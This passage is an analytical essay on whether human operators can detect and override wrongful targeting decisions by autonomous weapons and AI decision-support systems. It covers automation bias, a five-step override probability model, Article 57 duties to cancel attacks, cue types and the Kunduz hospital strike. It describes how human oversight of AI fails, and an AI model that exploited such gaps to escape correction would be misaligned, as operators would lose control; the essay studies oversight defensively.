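# Whether human operators can recognise and override wrongful actions by autonomous military systems

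## The operator's place and the steps of an override

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces use both, and both make mistakes. Some of those mistakes would break international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what a force may attack in war. A common assurance is that a human operator will notice such a mistake in time and override the machine. An override is any human act that refuses, cancels, suspends or changes a machine's decision or recommendation, such as rejecting a proposed target or halting an engagement the machine has begun.

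Operators do most of this through a screen and a set of controls. Puscas (2022) explains in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the interface lets them monitor the system's behaviour, and deactivate it or take over if it fails. When the weapon is far away, the interface is also the operator's only sensory connection to it. Besides supervision during use, Puscas lists two other forms of control: limits on the weapon itself (such as the types of target) and limits on where it may operate. Supervision matters most when those limits fail or when events make the plan outdated.

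### In the loop, on the loop, or taking advice

People use "human in the loop" loosely, generally to convey "a degree of direct human involvement" (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The phrase appears even in White House policy on nuclear weapons. It also has a stricter sense, which depends on what happens when the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, an operator examines the target the system recommends and approves or rejects the attack. The system cannot attack without approval, so it does not attack if the operator fails to respond. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. But when it finds a potential target, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need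 an Overhaul*.

With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a human supervisor stops it. Missile defence is the usual example, because incoming missiles leave little time to react. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptor missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its automatic engagement mode, in which Patriot fires at any threat that meets set parameters and the crew can only halt the engagement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

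A decision-support system does not fire weapons itself. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources. It presents users with a digital map, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). During the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). People decided whether to strike, but did so quickly. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the statement was authentic. That is about one target every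 three minutes, day and night, but we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on a single target, since many people can review targets in parallel.

The same equipment can be used with different degrees of human control. Patriot also has a semiautomatic mode, in which it identifies and ranks the threats but a person must order the engagement, and Kahn and colleagues describe an equivalent pair of settings on Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne air-defence system. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", although users reportedly run it with an operator in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. Whether a weapon has a human in the loop therefore depends on its setting and a standing order as much as on the machine itself, and a force can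 change both the setting and the order.

The default also affects how an operator can fail to stop a wrongful attack. An operator in the loop has to approve the attack for it to go ahead, whereas an operator on the loop can let it happen by doing nothing, whether through distraction, doubt, deference or slowness. In-the-loop control is safer in this respect, but this protection depends on the operator's readiness to withhold approval. An operator who approves everything on the screen does little more than delay each attack by a few seconds.

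### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) repeats a classic definition from psychology, in which people use the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An operator with this bias reads the label on the screen and stops looking for anything that might contradict it.

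The bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator never looks at an approaching aircraft because no alarm sounds. A commission error is following wrong advice from the machine. For example, the screen marks an aircraft as hostile and the operator approves the shot, even though the aircraft is keeping to an airline route.

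A single commission error does not prove automation bias. If a system's advice is right 95 times in 100 and the operator has no better information, following it every time is sensible but will still produce five commission errors. Automation bias means relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, so a researcher has to show that the operator had, or could easily have got, evidence that should have outweighed the advice.

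Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is the rejection of machine advice that is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* attributes overrides of accurate outputs to too little trust in the system and too much confidence in oneself. The same operator can show both faults at different times. A crew that has just watched its system misidentify an aircraft may well distrust the correct identifications that follow.

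### Five steps, and what they multiply to

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery is running in automatic mode, and the system classifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. Whether the crew can prevent the shot depends on five things.

An override first requires a visible cue, which is information available before the harm that shows the decision may be wrong. The aircraft might be flying too slowly for a missile, or its transponder might be sending the coded reply that identifies it as friendly. If the display shows neither, even an attentive crew has no basis for recognising the error. Next, somebody has to notice the cue among everything else on the screen. That person must then judge that the machine's decision is wrong, which is hard because a slow track might also be a drone and a missing transponder reply might mean the transponder is broken.

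An operator who has reached that judgement still has to choose to act on it. The operator may lack the authority to halt the engagement, or may fear being the one who let a missile through. Finally, the stop must take effect in time. Noticing, judging, deciding and pressing the button must all fit within the override window, which runs from the first visible cue to the last moment when the attack can still be stopped. The button must also work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that has failed.

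Researchers who study oversight of AI outside the military have arrived at much the same list. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the right information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. The paper places willingness under ability, together with authority, skill and coordination with colleagues. That grouping suits a hospital or a hiring office, two of the settings it discusses, but in a military chain of command, willingness to contradict a system that one's superiors have chosen to trust is a large enough problem to count as a separate step.

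Because every step has to succeed, the chance of a successful override is a product. For a decision that really is wrongful, write C for "a cue is visible", N for "the operator notices it", J for "the operator judges the decision wrong", A for "the operator chooses to act" and T for "the stop takes effect in time". Then

P(override succeeds) = P(C) × P(N | C) × P(J | C, N) × P(A | C, N, J) × P(T | C, N, J, A)

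The vertical bar means "given that", so P(N | C) is the chance that the operator notices a cue when there is one. The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each probability takes the earlier successes as given. It leaves out cases where an operator halts a wrongful attack for some unrelated reason.

The figures below are illustrative. They come from no experiment and serve only to show how the multiplication behaves, starting from 1,000 wrongful decisions.

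| Step | Chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded | Wrongful decisions still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A cue is visible | 0.8 | 800 |
| The operator notices it | 0.7 | 560 |
| The operator judges the decision wrong | 0.8 | 448 |
| The operator chooses to act | 0.9 | 403 |
| The stop takes effect in time | 0.8 | 323 |

The crew's chance of stopping a wrongful attack is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%, so roughly two wrongful attacks in three go ahead. Because no single step looks weak, an inspector who examined this crew one step at a time would probably pass it.

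If the operator noticed every visible cue, the overall success rate would rise only from 32% to 46%. If each of the five steps had a 90% probability, the overall rate would reach 59%, and raising it to 90% would require about 98% at every step. The overall rate also cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step. If a cue is visible in only 80% of cases, operators can stop at most 80% of wrongful attacks, however well trained, brave or fast they are.

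A single pressure can also lower several of these factors at once. Time pressure is the obvious candidate, because a hurried operator sees less, weighs it less well and has less time left to act. Suppose that hurry cuts the chance of noticing to 0.5, of judging correctly to 0.6 and of stopping the action in time to 0.6. The overall chance of success falls to 13%. A success rate measured in a calm exercise may therefore be a poor guide to how the same crew would perform under attack.

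The operator's place affects which steps of an override are difficult. For an operator in the loop, the last step takes almost no effort, because withholding approval stops the attack however long the operator takes. But pressure to answer quickly still makes noticing and judging harder. An operator on the loop faces the full difficulty of all five steps.

The chain also provides a way to test the general assurance that a human is present. The European Union's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts human oversight of automated decisions as effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An operator at a console satisfies a rule that requires a human, but whether outcomes improve depends on the product of the five steps. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that the mere presence of a person creates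 a false sense of security.

### Stopping the wrong thing

Overriding a machine can also cause harm when the machine is right, as it hopefully is most of the time. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from US aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. In air defence, a crew that wrongly halts an engagement may fail to stop a real missile heading for a ship or a city.

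Operators need to be able to tell bad decisions from good ones, because a crew that stopped every engagement would prevent every wrongful attack but be useless. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this as a problem in signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that developed around tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a noisy radar screen. The theory separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes wrongful decisions from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the person calls a decision wrong, regardless of the evidence. Training, orders or a recent accident can change response bias greatly without changing sensitivity.

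Two hypothetical crews show why the distinction matters. Each supervises 1,000 machine decisions, of which 20 are wrongful. The first crew stops 32% of the wrongful decisions and 5% of the sound ones, so it prevents about 6 wrongful attacks and calls off 49 proper ones. The second crew stops 60% of both kinds, so it prevents 12 wrongful attacks and calls off 588 proper ones. Stopping 60% of decisions at random would have worked just as well, though the second crew would look much better than the first to anyone who counted only the wrongful attacks prevented. The first crew has some ability to tell wrongful decisions from sound ones, but about eight in nine of its overrides are still mistakes because wrongful decisions are so rare in this example.

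Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that detects errors from a more demanding standard they call synergy. Synergy requires the overseer to intervene on wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. This is harder for military operators than for most overseers because both kinds of mistake can kill. If they let a wrongful attack through, civilians or friendly troops may die, and if they block a proper interception, the people it would have protected may die.

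## What the law and ethics ask an operator to stop

An operator needs a standard to tell a wrongful attack from a sound one. Most of that standard comes from international humanitarian law, particularly Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its principles apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction means a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and warships qualify by their nature. A hotel may qualify through its use, such as when it houses troops, but it loses that status when they leave.

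Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians and civilian objects. The law accepts that such an attack may kill civilians, but forbids it if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual result.

Precautions are the practical steps that keep an attack within these limits. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise so that bombs that missed would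 probably fall in the river and not on houses.

### The duty to break off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) is the rule closest to an override. It provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Quéguiner wrote as a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law. He sees the rule as useful even though the law already forbids such attacks, because in modern war the people who plan an attack are often not the people who carry it out. Someone involved at a later stage may learn what the planners did not know.

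Quéguiner describes two cases from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy that NATO believed to be military, planners began to doubt that it was, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. After reports of both military and civilian vehicles, NATO cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners could still be liable for not having had their doubts before the first wave. In the other case, a pilot had already launched an attack on an enemy radar when he noticed a church nearby. He could override the attack because he was still able to guide the weapon, and he steered it into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly.

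The duty also binds states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States, through customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Rule 19 of the organisation's study of customary law, which requires parties to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

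Article 57(2)(b) does not include the word "feasible", but this makes little difference in practice, because an operator cannot recall a weapon that was built without a way to do so. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles take about 100 minutes to reach their targets, but the duty has an effect during the flight only if the missile can receive an order to abort or divert.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon system begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, when the system no longer needs a person to select and engage targets. At that moment, the user must judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. On this view, a supervisor's ability to stop a strike later adds to that judgement but cannot replace it.

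### Apparent to whom, and from what information

Article 57(2)(b) does not name the person who must act. Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. Some states have tried to limit who is bound. Switzerland once accepted the precautions in Article 57(2) only for commanders at battalion level or above, but later withdrew that reservation. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying the Protocol that the duty to cancel falls only on people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

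Limiting the duty to stop an attack to cases where stopping it is practically possible is hard to dispute, but limiting it to people with the authority to do so is more worrying, because a force could exempt its console operators by never authorising them to halt an engagement. The ban on attacking civilians still applies to everyone. An operator who knows the target is a school bus and has a working stop control cannot use low rank or orders as an excuse for letting the attack continue.

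The word "apparent" sets a fairly high threshold for the duty to cancel an attack. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Brazil proposed "if they perceive" instead, and later recorded its understanding that "apparent" meant becoming aware. On this reading, the duty arises only when somebody has recognised the problem. An operator who overlooks a cue has not breached it, although somebody may have breached the separate duty to verify the target. So of the five steps in an override, Article 57(2)(b) mainly governs the last two, choosing to act and acting in time, while the duty to verify bears more on noticing and judging. However, Quéguiner does not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse, so a soldier who sees that something has changed may not simply assume that the planners were right.

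The relevant information is everything reasonably available at the time, from any source. For decision-support systems, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns against the "human rubber stamp", a person who launches an attack solely on the system's output. Quéguiner adds that forces need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment but must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. Time also matters, because the planners of a strike on a fixed building can check far more than a crew facing an incoming missile. That is partly why Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the use of years-old target data in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as hard to reconcile with the law.

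An operator may not see the decisive information because the system does not display it. Suppose a drone's camera records a red cross on the roof of a vehicle, but the software shows the operator only a box labelled "truck". The vehicle's protected status has not become apparent to any person, and the software cannot bear the duty to stop the attack, because the law places these judgements on humans. The United States offered a comparable defence after it bombed a hospital during the 1983 invasion of Grenada, although no such software was involved. It said the pilots could not have identified the building as a hospital.

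The drone operator has probably not breached the duty to cancel, so the legal question now concerns the people who chose and configured the system. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind and is therefore indiscriminate. It also argues that designers must enable users to monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its speed does not excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon.

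The ICRC, which is campaigning for a new treaty, acknowledges that states disagree about which limits already follow from existing law. Quéguiner found no obligation to buy the most precise weapons, and a government could argue by analogy that it need not buy the most informative display either. The argument about the choice of weapon is stronger, because Article 57 expressly covers that choice. Quéguiner also concludes that a force that has precise weapons must use them when practically possible. By the same reasoning, switching off a live camera feed to save time is harder to defend than never having had one.

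### Doubt, surrender and wounds

Operators will often be unsure whether a target is civilian. If there is doubt about a person, Additional Protocol I presumes that the person is a civilian. It makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. Whether the presumption for objects is also customary law is disputed, and the United States has criticised it. Just Security nevertheless cites the Pentagon's law-of-war manual in support of presuming that schools are civilian. Even without a presumption, an attacker in doubt must do everything feasible to find out more.

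In signal detection terms, a presumption of civilian status changes an operator's response bias but not their sensitivity. It calls for restraint on weaker evidence that someone is a civilian, so an operator who cannot tell a farmer from a fighter will hold fire more often but will be no better at telling them apart.

The presumption seems to conflict with the word "apparent", which suggests more than doubt, but the option to suspend an attack eases the conflict. Quéguiner describes an aircrew ordered to destroy a supposed command centre, who then see a protective emblem on it. They must pause, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. Without further confirmation that the target is military, they may not go ahead, even if they cannot prove that the building is a hospital. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon can do the same only if the system has a pause function and the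 situation allows a delay. In air defence, a pause of a few seconds may have the same effect as a cancellation.

The law also protects combatants who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. Recognising them can be difficult even for a person on the spot. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it and fire. A person's status can also change within seconds, so someone who was a lawful target when the operator approved the attack may be protected by the time the weapon arrives.

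### Which violations are easiest to judge

The table orders violations of these rules roughly from easiest to hardest for an operator to judge, although a poor image or an enemy ruse can make any of them harder.

| Why the attack would be unlawful | What the operator must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The target bears a genuine protective emblem | That the emblem is there | Seeing it |
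| The target is a civilian object | What the object is being used for now | Old data, or military and civilian objects that look alike |
| The target is surrendering or defenceless | What a gesture or posture means | Ambiguous signs and rapid change |
| The target is a civilian taking no direct part in the fighting | What the person is doing, and why | Intentions that no sensor records |
| The civilian harm would be excessive | The expected harm, the expected advantage and how they compare | Missing information and no formula for the comparison |

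Recognising a protective emblem is nearly a factual matter, and software may be able to help. The ICRC suggests that armed forces could develop tools to detect these emblems or alert troops to the presence of civilians.

The next three violations depend more on context. An enemy submarine has a sonar signature that sets it apart from a merchant ship, but a utility truck carrying soldiers may look just like one carrying fleeing families. Even a perfect image of a person may not show whether attacking them is lawful, because that can depend on their motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If the motive is personal gain, the thief remains protected from attack, but if the aim is to help the enemy, the thief is a lawful target for as long as this participation in hostilities lasts.

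Proportionality is the hardest to judge because the operator may never learn what advantage the commander expects. Quéguiner discusses a plan to stop an advancing army by destroying every bridge over a river. The main advantage comes only when all the bridges are down, so a pilot looking at one bridge may consider the attack on it disproportionate even though the whole operation is lawful. Some lawyers have concluded that only the people who give the orders should be criminally responsible in coordinated operations like this.

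Quéguiner thinks this goes too far. If a tank driver sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge, the driver must at least pause to let them leave, or ask for confirmation of the order. The driver needs to know only that the situation may have changed since the planners assessed it, not what the bridge is worth to the campaign.

This suggests giving operators the more manageable task of checking whether the facts still match the plan. Suppose planners approved a strike on an ammunition store, assuming no civilians would be nearby, and a full bus then stops beside it. An operator who knows what the planners assumed can see that their assessment no longer holds. The display therefore has to show the civilian estimate as well as the target. The method works less well for small changes. If the planners expected five civilian deaths and the operator now expects seven, only someone who knows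 the anticipated advantage can judge whether the attack is still lawful.

### Lawful attacks that are still wrong

Some attacks that an operator ought to stop would break none of these rules. Friendly fire is one example, since the principle of distinction protects civilians and not a force's own troops. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, considers an autonomous vessel that hunts submarines. He sees few legal difficulties, because a large metal object underwater is a military submarine and not a hospital or a school, but the submarine might belong to the vessel's own side.

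Scharre's best-known example is an incident in Afghanistan, which Burt (2018) dates to 2004. Scharre was with a sniper team on an exposed mountaintop near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six walked around their position with a few goats. The soldiers heard a radio chirp and realised she was reporting on them to the Taliban. She left, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the team later discussed how to handle a similar situation, they talked about detaining the person and searching for a radio, and nobody suggested shooting the girl.

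Scharre thinks it would have been legal to shoot the girl, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities. He still thinks it would have been wrong, because she didn't really understand what she was doing and somebody had pressed her into it. He says a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. In a later lecture, he asked how an engineer could build a robot that recognises when a legal act would still be wrong (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*).

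The example is persuasive about the soldiers, but a machine would have killed the girl only if its instructions were to attack every lawful target. If Scharre is right about her status, the law permitted an attack on her but did not require one, so a commander could have given the machine narrower instructions. The harder problem is that nobody can list in advance every case in which a decent person would hold fire.

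Article 57(2)(b) covers only unlawful attacks, so an operator who wants to stop a lawful attack like this one cannot rely on it. The freedom to refuse has to come from the commander's orders or the rules of engagement. The choice of standard also affects how an evaluator would score the operator. If only unlawful attacks count as wrongful, the evaluator would record sparing the girl as a mistaken override.

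## Which signs reveal a wrongful decision, and who can see them

Operators can notice and judge only the cues that reach them, and many never do. The soldiers on the Afghan mountaintop could see how young the girl was, and they heard her radio because she walked close by. An operator watching silent video from a high-flying drone might have seen only a small figure and some goats.

Scene cues come from the target and its surroundings, and record cues come from stored information, such as intelligence files and lists of protected sites. System cues come from the machine's own workings. Pattern cues appear only when somebody compares many decisions. Any of these cues can also appear when an attack is sound.

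| Kind of cue | Examples | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Why the attack may still be sound | What removes the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Raised hands, a wounded person, a medical emblem, civilians entering the area | Anyone with a live view of the target | Seconds for a gesture, minutes for a passing bus, years for a painted emblem | A soldier is waving to a comrade, a fighter is lying down to shoot, or the enemy is misusing the emblem | Darkness, distance, coarse images, camouflage, a lost video link |
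| Record | Old intelligence, an entry on a no-strike list, a change in a building's use | Analysts and headquarters staff, and the operator if the software passes it on | Until somebody changes the record | The old information is still correct, or the enemy has since moved into a listed building | A summary screen that drops the source and date, or databases that do not connect |
| System | Low confidence, sensors that disagree, a target outside the intended type or area, conditions unlike the tests | The operator, if the display includes it, and engineers who read the logs | From a fraction of a second to a whole mission | One sensor has a brief fault, or the target is half hidden but correctly identified | A display that shows only the final label, or a lost data link |
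| Pattern | Repeated errors about one group, place or type of vehicle | Whoever collects the results of many attacks | Weeks or months to emerge, then until somebody corrects the system | A few errors have clustered by chance | No investigation after strikes, or results scattered among units |

### From raised hands to repeated errors

Scene cues most directly concern the people the law protects, but they depend heavily on image quality. If each pixel of a video covers 10 centimetres of ground, a person seen from above is about five pixels wide, which may be enough for software to label the shape as a person. A hand covers about one pixel, which is too little detail to show whether someone is surrendering.

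A sharp image can be ambiguous too. Ramos (2026) points out in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure in a second-storey window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire.

Camouflage can affect the software and the operator differently. Photographs in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* show Russian trucks covered in white stripes or leaf-like swirls, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. A person still sees a truck, so an operator with a live view might correct the software's mistake. A net over an ambulance to hide it from drones is worse, because it hides the emblem on the roof from the operator as well as the software.

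Some signs of a wrongful decision appear only in records, so even the best video won't show them. A school and a barracks can have the same walls and yard, and the difference may be recorded only in a file. These signs last much longer than a gesture, but somebody has to look them up or build software that does. If a screen reads "command post, verified" without a date, the operator can't tell whether the target was verified yesterday or, as with the target data at Minab, years ago.

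Software can easily produce some cues. For example, it can compare coordinates to check whether a target lies outside the authorised area. Recognising that conditions differ from those in the tests is harder, because someone must first have recorded what the tests covered. A system tested in a dry summer may give no alarm when it encounters snow-covered vehicles in January.

Pattern cues take the longest to detect. Human Rights Watch warns that biased training data or programming could make autonomous weapons discriminate, and that operators who don't understand how a system reaches its results may be unable to correct them. A single decision rarely exposes such a bias. Suppose 2% of a system's attacks on vehicles are wrongful in general, but the rate is 8% for a type of vehicle that local farmers use. An operator who supervises 25 attacks on farm vehicles should expect two errors, but two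 or more would occur about 9% of the time even if the rate were 2%. A headquarters that pooled 500 such attacks would expect 40 errors instead of 10, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

That comparison works only if somebody finds out whom each attack hit. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian drone struck a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka in 2025, and that live video from a second drone left it unclear whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers. A force that does not know the result of a strike cannot count it as an error or a success. A pattern cue also comes too late for the people whose deaths revealed it, though it may protect people in later attacks.

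### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing at least 30 people. The crew was supposed to hit another building, which Taliban fighters had seized. People chose the target, not an autonomous weapon, though the crew had a computer that could locate targets from coordinates. The case is unusually well documented, and signs of the error were spread among people who failed to put them together.

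It was about 2 a.m., the aircraft was far away, and the crew could see no sign that the building was a hospital, according to Connecticut Public (2015). The crew also saw no gunfire or other hostile activity from the building. Because they believed it was full of fighters, this absence was a sign of a possible mistake.

A summary memo from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, confirms that MSF had supplied the right coordinates and that the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. But Vincens (2016) reported that the aircrew had no access to the list during the flight. Headquarters had access to the list and received the coordinates of the building that the crew was about to attack, but nobody there realised that they matched an entry on it. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the gunship opened fire one minute after sending those coordinates.

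The aircraft's system gave the crew confusing cues. Afghan forces had passed on the correct coordinates for the Taliban building, but when the crew entered them, the system pointed to an open field, according to the military account in Texas Public Radio (2016). The crew then searched by eye for a building matching a description relayed by radio, and settled on the hospital. A crew member operating a television sensor warned that this might be the wrong target. As the aircraft came closer, the system began to indicate the right building, about 400 metres from the hospital. The US commander, quoted by Connecticut Public, said the crew was "fixated on the physical description" and paid no attention to the corrected location.

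These accounts mention no pattern cue, but one might have helped. If the targeting system often misplaced distant targets and corrected itself at closer range, a log of earlier flights could have shown this, and a crew that knew the pattern would have had reason to wait for the second reading. At Kunduz, the first reading may instead have given the crew a reason to ignore the computer when it was right.

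Hospital staff reached headquarters by telephone at 2:20 a.m., after the firing had begun, but The Washington Times reported that the command cell took 17 minutes to realise the mistake. The gunship had ended its 29-minute attack by then.

### Why plausible errors are hardest to catch

The hospital was a believable target. *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack 'shocking,' medical group says* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) carried a statement in which MSF complained that the hospital appeared to have been the closest large building to the open field and to have "roughly matched" the description. Somebody would probably have objected at once if the crew had chosen a bridge.

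An error is plausible when the available evidence fits a sound attack about as well as a wrongful one. A cue's usefulness therefore depends on how much more often it accompanies wrongful decisions than sound ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the two crews, that 20 in every 1,000 decisions are wrongful, and that a cue appears in 60% of the wrongful decisions and 5% of the sound ones. In 1,000 decisions, the operator will see the cue 61 times, and 12 of those attacks will be wrongful. That is about one in five, so it is well worth pausing when the cue appears.

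Now suppose the same cue appears in 30% of sound decisions, because many legitimate targets look like that too. The operator will see it 306 times, but still only 12 of those attacks, about one in 25, will be wrongful. The cue is as visible as before, but catching those 12 errors now means interrupting 294 proper attacks, so most operators would soon learn to ignore it.

Agreement among several sources can make an error look more plausible. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

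Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If each source is wrong one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If all three sources expect the enemy on the same slope, they may be wrong together almost as often as one source alone. The same applies to three matching icons on a screen that all come from one old intelligence report. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his own account every input he had pointed the same way, so the software could have found a contradiction only with another source.

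Missing evidence is especially easy to overlook. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by ICRAC, a group of researchers who campaign for limits on robotic weapons, warns that operators under time pressure suppress doubt, look for confirmation and ignore evidence that they need but do not have. The lack of gunfire from the Kunduz hospital is an example of such missing evidence. Displays normally mark what sensors have detected, so an operator must remember to ask why something expected is not there.

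### What a confidence score leaves out

Many systems attach a confidence score to each identification. If the scores are well calibrated, about 94 in 100 objects labelled "vehicle, 94%" will be vehicles. This is useful, but the score applies only to the identification the system was trained to make. An operator cannot tell from the score who is inside the vehicle, whether a bus has stopped beside it or whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

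The confidence score a system gives an object can be much higher than the probability that the object is a lawful target. If three in ten vehicles on a road are military and the system cannot tell them from the others, an object labelled "vehicle, 94%" has only about a 28% chance of being a military vehicle (0.94 × 0.3). A more specific label, such as "military truck", would narrow the gap but not close it, because the truck might be carrying wounded soldiers under a protective emblem that the camera cannot see.

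A model's confidence figure also depends on how engineers obtain it. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of getting confidence figures from GPT-4o-mini, a small AI model that can interpret images, using 500 pictures of targets. The model's accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of its confidence figures varied much more. One method produced the fewest cases of false confidence, about 2%, while another had the smallest average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, about 5 percentage points. Newer models may well do better on both measures. An operator could therefore see different percentages for the same picture from the same model, depending on which method the designer chose.

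In the field, a classifier may also encounter objects that fit none of its categories. A common type divides a total score of 100% among the categories it knows, so if it knows only tanks, trucks and buses, it will divide the score for a combine harvester among those three. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a ship-recognition system in which similarly low scores for several classes indicate that a vessel may be of an unfamiliar type. The system then asks the user to decide whether the vessel is civilian or military. But an unfamiliar object that closely resembles one known category may receive a high score, and then the display gives no such warning.

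This matters for any arrangement that sends only doubtful cases to a person. *Careful Judge* (2026), which is about decisions shared between people and AI in general, describes a simple version. If the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, its answer stands. Otherwise, every answer remains possible and a person reviews the case.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 decisions exceed the confidence threshold and 97% of them are correct, while only 70% of the other 100 are correct. The person reviews those 100, including the 30 errors, but the 27 confident errors go ahead without review. These are likely to include many of the plausible errors. *Careful Judge* gives confident errors a higher score than uncertain ones when engineers calibrate the system on cases with known answers, which can lead to a stricter threshold. Once the system is in use, however, nobody knows the right answers, so a confident error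 looks the same as a correct confident decision.

### What operators' screens show

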